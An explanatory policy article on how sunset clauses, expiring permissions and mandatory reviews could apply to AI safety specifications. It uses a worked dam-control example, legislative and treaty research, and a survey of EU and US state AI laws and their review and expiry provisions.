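# Sunset clauses, expiry dates and mandatory periodic review for AI safety specifications

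## What does it mean for an AI safety specification to expire or come up for review?

An AI safety specification is a precise statement, ideally a mathematical one, of which effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are acceptable. Some researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to prove that a system meets such a specification before anyone uses it. A correct proof stays valid, but the agreement on the specification can become outdated, because people reach it at a particular time, with particular knowledge and for a particular system. Legislators and treaty negotiators face the same problem with ordinary rules, and they sometimes give a rule an end date or require a review by a fixed date. Both devices could apply to AI safety specifications. Their effect would depend on exactly what expires, and therefore on how the specification and the proof are related.

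### What a proof of safety establishes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how such proofs might work. It argues that testing is not enough, because testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day. The paper instead proposes a family of methods, called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how the system's outputs affect them. The safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is the program or procedure that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification, given the world model.

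In a simple fictional case, a water company wants an AI system to run the gates of its dam. The company, its regulator and the residents of the valley below agree on one rule: the water must never pass 100 units on the gauge. Their agreement ends on 31 December 2029.

Engineers need a world model to prove anything about the water level. Without one, they could prove facts only about the commands the AI sends to the gates. Suppose that in their model, rivers bring in at most 8 units of water a day and the gates can release up to 10. Each morning's level is the previous morning's level plus inflow minus release. Suppose also that whenever the morning level is above 92, the AI releases at least the excess over 92 during the day. The proof takes two steps.

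- If the level starts at 92 or below, a day's inflow of 8 cannot carry it past 100.
- If the level starts at some higher value *L*, no greater than 100, the next morning's level is at most *L* + 8 − (*L* − 92), which is 100. The release this requires never exceeds 8, and the gates can manage 10.

The level measured each morning therefore never passes 100. The proof would be much harder for a neural network controller, but it too would show only that the level stays at or below 100 if the inflow and gates behave as they do in the model.

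Critics of the approach have questioned that "if". Andrew Dickson, for example, objects that such guarantees apply to simplified representations of the world, not to the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants the point and argues that a model can be useful without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true without specifying the actual temperature. Similarly, engineers using the inflow limit don't need to predict the rain, as long as daily inflow really can't exceed 8 units.

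*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a general form for these guarantees that already includes time: if a condition A holds at time *t*₀, then the probability that a condition B holds at time *t*₁ lies within a stated range. For the reservoir, A might be a level of 100 or less this morning, and B a level of 100 or less on the agreement's last day. The guarantee covers the period between the two times, but it does not specify when to reconsider whether B is still the right condition to require.

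### Why the specification is a matter for agreement

The proof doesn't determine that the ceiling should be 100. The company earns more from a fuller reservoir, while the residents bear the risk of a flood. A ceiling of 90 would reduce both the earnings and the risk, and 105 would increase them, but the mathematics would be just as sound. Probabilities raise the same issue. One specification that Dalrymple offered as an illustration allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have escaped harm had it done nothing. A limit of one in a million would be harder to prove but would make an equally good theorem.

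In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system, the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also see an advantage in writing the specification precisely, because regulators and outsiders can then inspect and dispute it.

*Safeguarded AI* was the founding thesis of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In it, Dalrymple acknowledged that the idea carries a substantial risk, because a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications also works for specifications that ignore some of the people they affect. The thesis therefore included a "sociotechnical gate", a set of processes for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications and to decide whether any new deployment, release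 or publication should go ahead.

*Safeguarded AI* (2024), a later call for proposals from ARIA with £3.4 million in funding, invited researchers to work out the details. It asked for methods of deliberation, bargaining solutions for cases where stakeholders' goals cannot be reconciled, and ways to elicit "societal risk curves". These curves, used in nuclear power and aviation, plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, and can mark the limit of what a society will accept. ARIA then funded six teams from fields including economics, law and practical philosophy.

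The programme has since changed direction. It originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted checking system, could hold powerful AI systems to agreed specifications. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme meant to pay for would probably arrive without its help. ARIA stopped selecting a team to build them and broadened its work on tools for mathematical assurance. The new programme director, Nora Ammann, issued a second version of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reported that the £18 million once set aside for machine learning had gone to the tools and that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

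Agreement on specifications remained after the change and may matter more now. Ammann argued that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to understand and audit. When proofs are easy to produce, people can repeatedly confirm that a system meets its specification, but this doesn't keep the specification up to date.

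### How a specification goes stale while its proof stays valid

The most obvious cause is that real conditions stop matching the model. If a storm brings 15 units of water in a day, a reservoir that starts at 100 will reach 105 by the next morning, even with its gates fully open. The proof is still correct, because it covered only days with 8 units or fewer.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which the change goes unnoticed. An autonomous vehicle drives a million test miles safely, but other drivers then grow used to such vehicles and drive more aggressively around them, so the original assessment may no longer hold. They expect the use of powerful AI to create many novel situations like this. They also show how a guarantee weakens over time. If a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification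 in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is about 96% over one year and about 69% over ten. The true probability may be higher, but the proof does not establish that.

A specification can also become outdated when the AI system or its job changes. If the company installs a new controller, the old proof doesn't cover it, but a new proof fixes that without the parties having to meet. A new use can create a danger that the specification doesn't cover, and no proof can fix that. Suppose the company starts opening the gates for an hour at a time to sell electricity at peak prices. The verifier confirms that the level stays below 100, but sudden surges of water sweep down a riverbed where people fish. The three parties set only a maximum level because the AI moved the gates slowly at the time, and overflow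 was the danger they had in mind.

Finally, the parties may change their minds about acceptable risk even if the river, dam and software stay the same. The residents may want a ceiling of 95 after a flood in another valley, or the company may want 103 after two dry summers, perhaps with farmers' support. In the terms of ARIA's call for proposals, the risk curve has moved, and a design that was on the acceptable side of it is now on the other side. Rerunning the verifier cannot detect this change, because the verifier takes the ceiling of 100 as given.

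That last case shows the limit of one safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could deploy an AI system for a finite period only. If nobody has verified the system for redeployment by the end of that period, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. This recurring check is a strong defence against an outdated controller, and against an outdated world model if engineers revise the model each time. But it tests only whether the system meets the specification. For the parties to reconsider the specification itself, the expiry or review date has to apply to their agreement.

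### Sunset clauses, review clauses and what silence does

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless those in charge renew it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date but leaves the rule in force. The default is what applies if the date passes without a decision. A rule or permission lapses when it ends because nobody renewed it in time. In the reservoir agreement, missing the date under a review clause would leave the 100-unit ceiling unchanged. A sunset clause would end something, but the agreement as described so far doesn't specify what.

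"This agreement ends on 31 December 2029" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the ceiling ends, and the AI can then fill the reservoir as high as the company likes. In that case the ceiling is an *expiring constraint*, a limit on the AI system that ends on a set date, so the system becomes freer if nobody acts. Or it could mean that the AI's authority to run the gates ends, and it must then hand them over. That authority is an *expiring permission*, an authorisation to operate that ends on a set date, so the system is stopped or restricted if nobody acts. The finite deployment period that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is of this second type, as is the time-limited AI hardware they list among nearer-term projects.

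| Device | Wording for the reservoir | If nobody acts by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | "The parties shall re-examine the ceiling by 31 December 2029." | The ceiling and the AI's authority both continue. |
| Expiring constraint | "The ceiling of 100 applies until 31 December 2029." | The AI continues without a ceiling. |
| Expiring permission | "The AI may run the gates, within the ceiling, until 31 December 2029." | The AI stops or falls back to a restricted mode. |

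The bottom two rows are both sunset clauses, and a lawyer might describe either by saying that the specification has expired, but they have opposite effects on safety. They also give the parties opposite incentives to negotiate. With an expiring constraint, a company that wants a fuller reservoir gains by letting talks drag on past the deadline. With an expiring permission, the company loses its controller if talks fail, so it has a strong reason to get the regulator and the residents negotiating in good time, while anyone who wants the AI gone can stay away. Any claim that AI safety rules should "have a sunset clause" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what ends.

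Letting a permission expire is not automatically safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car would be dangerous, and they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring a system to a safe state. Similarly, a dam in a storm needs someone or something to work its gates. The parties might name a baseline ruleset, a simple, restrictive set of rules that the system reverts to when its current rules expire, such as holding the water below 80. They might also add a terminal condition, which sets the state the system must be in when its specification ends, so that whoever takes over does not inherit a lake that is already full. Which default suits which system is a separate and contested choice.

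### Dates, event triggers and conditions

An event trigger is a defined occurrence that brings a review forward from its scheduled date. For the reservoir, the parties could name as triggers any day with more than 8 units of inflow, the installation of a new controller, or the use of the gates for a new purpose. The sociotechnical gate in ARIA's first thesis worked largely this way, since its go/no-go decisions came with each new deployment, release or publication.

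Software can watch for some triggers, but it can't detect a change in what the residents will tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the system or switching to the backup if they appear. This monitoring would catch a day with 9 units of inflow and protect the valley that night. The parties can separately agree that the same reading requires them to meet.

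Conditions differ from both. Suppose the regulator rules that the AI may not raise the water above 90 until the regulator has accepted a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. That rule has no date, so if the company never submits a safety case, or the regulator never reads it, the limit of 90 stays for good. If the rule instead says "until 1 June 2027", it becomes an expiring constraint, which ends that day even if nobody has produced any evidence. The regulator can also combine the two by accepting the safety case for only three years. The company must then justify the higher level with evidence, and do so again before the three years run out, or the limit returns to 90.

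## Why force a review instead of waiting until someone asks for a change?

The argument for forcing a review starts with situations where a party has good reasons for a change but can't get one. If a party with good reasons could usually get a change, it would work well for the company, the regulator and the residents to leave dates out of their agreement and meet only when one of them wanted a change. That would also spare them needless meetings.

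### Rules that one party can keep in place

Suppose changing the ceiling requires the consent of all three parties. After the flood in the next valley, the residents ask for 95. The company earns more at 100, so it refuses, and it doesn't have to give a reason or even attend a meeting. The ceiling stays at 100, even though the parties might not agree to it if they were starting afresh.

Thomas Jefferson made an early version of this argument in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He held that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires at that age. To the objection that later generations can repeal whatever they dislike, he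 argued that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent", because no government lets the majority have its way without impediment. Representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt public councils, and every proposal faces checks. He therefore considered a law of limited duration "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

Elbridge Gerry warned the first US Congress that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a tax law that had no end date (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because he expected it to make legislators vote publicly on the army at regular intervals, which would give opponents an occasion to raise the alarm. Madison doubted Jefferson's scheme, replying that generations overlap and that lobbying before each expiry would bring instability and faction.

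The American political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the proposal for modern government in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), which called for time limits on the statutes that set up government agencies. He complained that Congress gave agencies broad powers and then had no real means of imposing rules on them. If the statutes expired, Congress would have to decide again what it wanted the agencies to do. Adler and Walker (2020) make a modern case for regular reauthorisation, though they concede that its drawbacks may sometimes outweigh its benefits.

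Gersen points to a gap in Hamilton's reasoning. Repealing a law is harder than letting it lapse, but a later legislature might well repeal one that was plainly against the public interest. Hamilton's argument is therefore strongest for rules that are only somewhat out of date, which few people will work to remove.

With an end date, the single house that could have blocked a repeal in Gerry's example can block a renewal instead, so a veto remains. A review clause does less, because the company can attend the meeting and refuse to change anything. Compulsory discussion may embarrass the company or put its reasons on record, but Jefferson's argument supports expiry rather than review alone. How the parties then bargain depends on what replaces the expired rule.

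### What the parties learn after signing

Even when the parties never obstruct one another, a second decision a few years after signing is more likely to be right than the first, because they know more by then. Gersen calls legislating in steps "staged decisionmaking".

This reasoning holds only if the question has a right answer given the facts. The facts determine whether more than 8 units of water can flow in on one day, but not how much flood risk the residents should bear. A review of the accepted risk can record a change of mind, but it can't correct an error in the same sense. Gersen adds that legislators may examine a law less carefully because they regard it as provisional. And if the first decision was probably right, a second one takes time and gives opponents a chance to undo the first.

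Gersen thinks the case for temporary laws is strongest for newly recognised risks. People judge a danger partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so they may overreact after a disaster, and legislators will often act on that pressure whatever scholars advise. A temporary law lets them respond right away without committing permanently. The same bias can also lead people to ignore a risk until a disaster happens, so a later review might find that the law was right, or too weak.

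A fixed return date can also improve the information the regulator gets. The company knows its controller better than the regulator does and may prefer not to disclose faults. If it must come back in three years, the regulator can penalise it at that point for misleading everyone now. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors often fund a project in stages and can abandon it at each one.

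Treaties offer some evidence that negotiators think this way. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, modelled a treaty's limited duration as insurance against unpredictable events. In the model, states use limited terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. The predictions held up in a random sample of agreements. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes that research programme's dataset of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, most from the last three decades of the twentieth century. One set of coders judged how uncertain the circumstances were, and a separate set recorded the terms. Sixty per cent of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and more than half had a limited duration.

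The data show that states choose limited terms when they face uncertainty, but not that the resulting treaties work better. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate also significantly influences duration.

### How a review can turn a refusal into an acceptance

Parties may accept a rule on trial that they would refuse as a permanent one, if they expect to learn something from the trial. Suppose the regulator proposes a new limit on how fast the AI may open the gates, to protect people fishing downstream. The limit is equally likely to be worth +3 a year to the company, through fewer damages claims and repairs, or −4, through lost sales at peak prices. The company will know which after one year of operation.

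If the limit is permanent, its expected value each year is half of 3 minus half of 4, or −0.5. Over ten years the total is −5, so the company refuses the limit.

Now suppose the parties review the limit after one year and keep it only if it has proved good for the company. The first year is still worth −0.5. Each of the other nine years is equally likely to be worth 3, if the limit is kept, or 0, if it has ended. That averages 1.5 a year, so the total is −0.5 + 9 × 1.5 = 13, and the company accepts.

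The gain comes entirely from dropping the limit when it turns out badly. If renewal is automatic, each of the last nine years is worth −0.5 again, the total returns to −5, and the company refuses. Less extreme failures reduce the gain without removing it:

| Arrangement | Expected value to the company over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permanent limit | −5 |
| Review after one year, always reaching the right answer | 13 |
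| Review after one year, reaching the right answer three times in four | about 5 |
| Review after one year, but an even chance of renewal without looking | 4 |
| Automatic renewal | −5 |

The company would refuse if it thought the chance of renewal without looking was above about 72%, so the record of renewals matters. The quality of the evidence matters too. If the first year is unusually dry, the AI may hardly need to open the gates, and the parties will learn little about the limit.

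The calculation also depends on the company being able to escape a bad limit at the review. The review is worth nothing to the company if the limit stays in force unless everyone agrees to end it and the residents always object. The company also wouldn't need a review date if it could drop a permanent limit on its own at any time.

Suppose the limit is worth 2 a year to the residents, whatever it does to the company. A permanent limit would be worth 20 to them over the ten years, but the company refuses it. A limit with a review is worth 2 in the first year and an average of 1 in each of the next nine, or 11 in all. The residents gain from the compromise, but they face an even chance of losing the protection after a year for reasons unrelated to safety.

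This is a weakness of an expiring constraint. The same arithmetic can favour safety if the parties instead grant a permission on a trial basis. Suppose the company wants the AI to open the gates quickly for peak sales, and doing so is equally likely to be worth +3 or −4 a year to the residents. The residents would refuse permanent permission but accept a one-year trial, and if the trial went badly, the AI would end up under tighter control.

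### Whether end dates win agreement in practice

Opponents of a law may resist it less if they expect another chance to defeat it. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tested whether sunset clauses help bills pass the US Congress, using bills from 2007 to 2009. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports the raw figures. In a random sample of 1,025 bills, about 31% contained some time limit. Thirteen per cent of bills with sunset clauses became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones.

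Sunsets might not cause the gap, because legislators choose which bills receive them and may add one to a bill that was already in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore needed a factor that affected whether a bill included a sunset but did not otherwise affect its chance of passing. They used the legislator's number of children. They estimated that including a sunset had an average effect of 60%, and about 20% among bills that already included one. If the 60% is a relative increase, it would raise a bill's chance of passing from 5% to 8%. The estimate would be wrong if family size were linked to success in some other way, for instance if legislators with more children were more senior and senior legislators passed more bills.

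Underhill and Ayres studied individual opinions instead. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults, recruited online, to read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, neutral or conservative slant, and it had either no sunset, a standard sunset after five years, or a conditional sunset, which would end the law after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale.

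Neither kind of sunset clause increased support overall. Both increased support for conservative laws, especially among liberals, but conservatives did not become more willing to back liberal laws. Tying expiry to evidence didn't produce significantly more support than setting a plain date.

The lack of an overall effect is the more reliable finding, because Underhill and Ayres designed the sample to detect an overall effect. They warn that the groups of liberals and conservatives were too small for equally reliable comparisons, and they did not correct for running many statistical tests. The participants were members of the public with nothing to bargain over, whereas legislators may trade a sunset clause for votes even if it changes nobody's opinion.

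Compromise aside, Congress also uses sunsets because an expiring tax cut has a lower official cost, which makes it easier to get past budget rules. Underhill and Ayres note that the 2017 tax cuts had a projected cost of $1.5 trillion over ten years with their end dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, blames the ease of evading such rules for the rise of temporary tax law. Fewer than two dozen tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, and more than a hundred a decade later. A safety agreement wouldn't gain this budget advantage, so the figures from Congress may overstate how much an end date would help.

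Treaty negotiations are a closer parallel. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been very hard to settle if the agreement had not had a limited term. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

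In the 1960s, the negotiators of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to reassure sceptics with a clause requiring a review conference after five years. There, countries without nuclear weapons could challenge those that had them to show progress on disarmament. *Networked Nonproliferation* reports that opposition to indefinite duration was nevertheless "palpable". The final treaty had both the review clause and an initial term of 25 years.

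### The costs of returning to the table

Kysar's main political objection is that expiry dates give legislators repeated chances to extract favours. An interest group that depends on an expiring tax break must lobby for it each time it comes up for renewal, and legislators can demand something in return. Gersen replies that a rational group should offer less for a benefit that lasts a shorter time. If a law is worth *v* in its first year and the group values each later year at δ times the year before, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) and a temporary one is worth less. But Gersen concedes that legislators might still collect more in total from a series of short deals.

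An expiring permission for an AI system would invite this kind of lobbying. The company would have much more to lose at each renewal than any one resident, so it would probably lobby harder. Repeated contact with the regulator discourages the company from hiding faults, but also gives it more chances to apply pressure. Kysar recommends a general presumption against temporary legislation but would weaken it for emergencies and experiments, and an early AI safety specification can reasonably be considered an experiment.

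Expiry can also discourage investment in compliance. Suppose a warning system for the riverbed would cost the company 6 and be worth 1 a year for as long as the limit on gate speed lasted. If the limit were certain to last ten years, the company would gain 4 after paying for the system. If the limit has an even chance of ending after the first year and otherwise lasts all ten, the expected benefit is only 5.5, and the company won't buy the system. Underhill and Ayres cite a similar concern that expiring tax credits for renewable energy may deter the long-term investments they are meant to encourage.

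A longer term reduces this problem, and so does changing what expires. If the company's permission to use fast gate movements expires after three years, and renewal depends on showing that nobody downstream came to harm, the warning system helps the company keep its permission. Staged venture capital works similarly, because the entrepreneur must perform well to receive the next payment.

Reviews also take time from people who may have more urgent work. From 1976, many American states passed laws that scheduled agencies for termination unless a review saved them. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney in which twelve states had given up the reviews, partly because they were expensive and partly because they closed fewer agencies than legislators had hoped. Gersen cautions against counting only the work of renewal, because a permanent law also takes work when opponents try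 to repeal it and supporters have to defend it. Opponents of a short-lived law can save their effort for the expiry date. Whether a short-lived or a permanent law takes more work in total depends mainly on how long the term is and how hard renewal is.

In the ten-year calculation, a review could cost the company up to 13 and still leave it better off than with no agreement. A second review a year later would only add to the cost, because the first would have settled the question. Some changes don't need a meeting. Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, prefers laws that update themselves as conditions change. The reservoir agreement could lower the ceiling automatically when the forecast is bad, but it could respond only to changes its drafters had foreseen.

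Rivals may also worry that a temporary promise is weak. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation between states as two linked problems, bargaining over the terms and then enforcing them. A short agreement makes bargaining easier because each side gains less by holding out for better terms, but it can make enforcement harder. Suppose two competing AI developers agree not to let a system modify its own code unsupervised. Each complies partly because it would lose the other's future cooperation by cheating. If one expects no renewal, that reason weakens as the end date approaches.

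Koremenos argues that a longer treaty isn't necessarily a more serious commitment. States kept to the coffee agreements because each one was in their interest for its limited term, and cooperation continued through a series of them. Some permanent treaties last because they require so little. Monitoring and penalties can also make a temporary promise credible, and some of the superpowers' arms control agreements had a limited duration. This argument is persuasive where the parties can check on each other, as coffee importers could by policing the quotas. Developers who can't inspect each other's systems would have less reason to trust a promise that is about to expire.

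Rival developers may also disagree about how long an agreement should last. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts an agreement that is hard to leave. By the same logic, a developer that expects to pull ahead would prefer an early end date, while its competitor would prefer to lock in the current terms for longer. A short agreement may be the only one the stronger developer will sign, but its competitor would then negotiate the next one from a weaker position.

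## Which AI laws and company safety policies already carry expiry or review dates?

Few AI rules have an end date. Most of the main safety rules that legislators had passed by late 2026 require a review instead, and the existing terms stay in force if the review never happens. Three partial exceptions are a Utah law with a repeal date, a filing that developers must renew to keep operating in New York, and powers that the European Commission holds for five years at a time.

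None of these rules is a safety specification in the mathematical sense. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop frontier models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text of the state's RAISE Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the same thresholds for California's SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely tracking both laws.

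The California and New York laws require each large developer to publish and follow a framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A framework is the closest existing equivalent of an AI safety specification, although the company writes it alone.

| Rule | Who reviews what | How often | If the date passes without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The European Commission reviews the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and later the whole Act | Yearly for the lists; every four years from 2029 for the Act | The Act continues |
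| EU AI Act, Article 97 | The European Parliament and the Council can end the Commission's power to update parts of the Act | Every five years, first in 2029 | The power renews itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Each signatory assesses its own framework | At least every 12 months | The framework continues |
| California, SB 53 | Each large developer reviews its framework; a state department reviews the law's definitions | Yearly | Both continue; the developer risks a fine |
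| New York, RAISE Act: framework | Each large developer reviews its framework; a state office can recommend changes to the Act | Yearly | Both continue; the developer risks a fine |
| New York, RAISE Act: disclosure statement | Each large developer renews its ownership and contact details | Every two years | The developer loses its right to operate in the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor checks each large developer's compliance | Yearly, from 2028 | The law continues; the developer risks a fine |
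| Utah, AI Policy Act | The legislature decides whether to keep the Act | By July 2027 | The Act ends |
| White House Accord | The signatory companies meet to set standards | "Regularly" | The commitments continue |

### The European Union's reviews

Article 112 of the AI Act sets several review deadlines for the Commission, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications and scoring people's credit. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new categories, whether more systems should carry transparency duties, and how to make supervision more effective. It must issue a public report on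 the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and a separate assessment of enforcement by 2 August 2031.

The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology and effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, so it may conclude that nothing needs to change. Article 112 specifies no consequence if the Commission misses a review date. The Parliament or a member state could in principle take the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, but companies would have to follow the existing rules in the meantime.

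In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, also creates a review that is triggered by events and has no set date. If a company under investigation offers commitments to fix a problem, the EU's AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The triggers do not include a change in how much risk the public will accept.

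### Postponed start dates

The Omnibus delayed the start of two sets of requirements in the Act, neither of which has an end date. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone parts of the Act so that standards and support would be ready. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

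The Omnibus amends Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112, so it postpones the requirements without postponing the reviews. The Commission's first four-yearly evaluation is still due in August 2028. By then, the Commission will have eight months of experience with the rules for listed high-risk uses, instead of the two years it would have had on the original timetable. The requirements for toys and lifts will start on the day the evaluation is due. When the report on the whole Act is due a year later, the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the rules for listed uses instead of 36. If reviewing a rule is valuable mainly because the parties know more by then, this change removes much of the value of the first reviews.

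A postponement can also have lasting effects. Suppose a private firm starts selling software that filters job applications in November 2027, a month before the high-risk requirements apply. Under Article 111, the requirements will cover that software only if its design later changes significantly. Under the original start date, they would have applied from the software's first day on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but the Act sets no deadline of this kind for most private systems.

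People who want to keep a rule have to act before its end date, whereas people who want to avoid a rule have to act before its start date, because otherwise it takes effect automatically. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the publication of the EU's amendments to 24 July. They took effect three days later, six days before the high-risk requirements would have begun.

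Colorado's legislators passed an AI Act in 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026. They postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. An approaching start date can therefore make legislators reconsider a rule much as a sunset clause would, but only until the rule takes effect.

### Yearly reviews in the American states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires each large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year, so a developer can leave the framework unchanged if it decides that no update is appropriate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, overstates this as a duty to update the framework annually. Mayer Brown describes a yearly duty to review and update the framework under California's SB 53.

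Both states also collect information more often than once a year. Every three months, large developers must normally send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Such a report doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the rules. The closest thing to an event trigger for review is in the developer's framework, which must describe any criteria the developer has chosen for when to update it.

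State officials must also review the laws themselves. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions. Such updates could matter a great deal, because the laws cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, those models will fall outside the laws. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services must report every year from January 2028 and include "recommended updates to this article, if any".

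If an official misses the deadline for these recommendations, or the legislature ignores them, the definitions stay as they are. A developer has more reason to keep to its own review schedule. California's *SB 53* provides for a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the state's attorney general enforces. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that skips a yearly review that its framework requires therefore seems to risk a penalty, although the old framework would still apply.

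Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 each large developer must pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

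An outside auditor is less likely than the developer to overlook a failure, but does not question the rules themselves. A developer can therefore pass an audit every year while following an outdated rule.

### Provisions that do expire

Utah's AI Policy Act has the clearest sunset clause among these laws. The Act, passed in 2024, created a state office for AI policy and required businesses to disclose in some situations that a customer was dealing with generative AI. Legislators scheduled its repeal for 1 May 2025, then in March 2025 moved the date to 1 July 2027. If the legislature does nothing, the Act's restrictions on businesses will end on that date.

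*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, part of the RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially.

The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about safety. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current statement. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered developer's revenue. The attorney general can seek larger penalties, but those are also financial, so a lapse would probably cost the developer money but not force it to switch off its model.

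New York could make the filing a safety renewal by requiring an up-to-date safety case with each statement. Under the current law, a developer could renew on time with a seriously outdated framework, or lose its permission because it forgot to report a new address. None of the other laws in the table makes permission to operate depend on a new decision that the system is still safe enough.

Article 97 of the EU AI Act puts a time limit on the Commission's power to amend certain parts of the Act without new legislation, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the most demanding duties on general-purpose models. The main grant of power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It is then extended automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power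 at least nine months before the end, but the extension does not require the Parliament or the Council to review the report.

The power therefore continues unless opponents act, so the five-year term works more like a scheduled opportunity to object than a sunset clause. The timing also weakens the decision, because the Parliament and the Council have until about the start of May 2029 to object, three months before the Commission's report on the whole Act is due. They will have the evaluation from August 2028, but it can draw on only eight months of experience with the high-risk rules.

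If either institution objected, the high-risk list would remain in force, but the Commission would lose its power to update it quickly. The yearly assessment of the lists would also stop, because Article 112 requires it only while the Commission holds that power.

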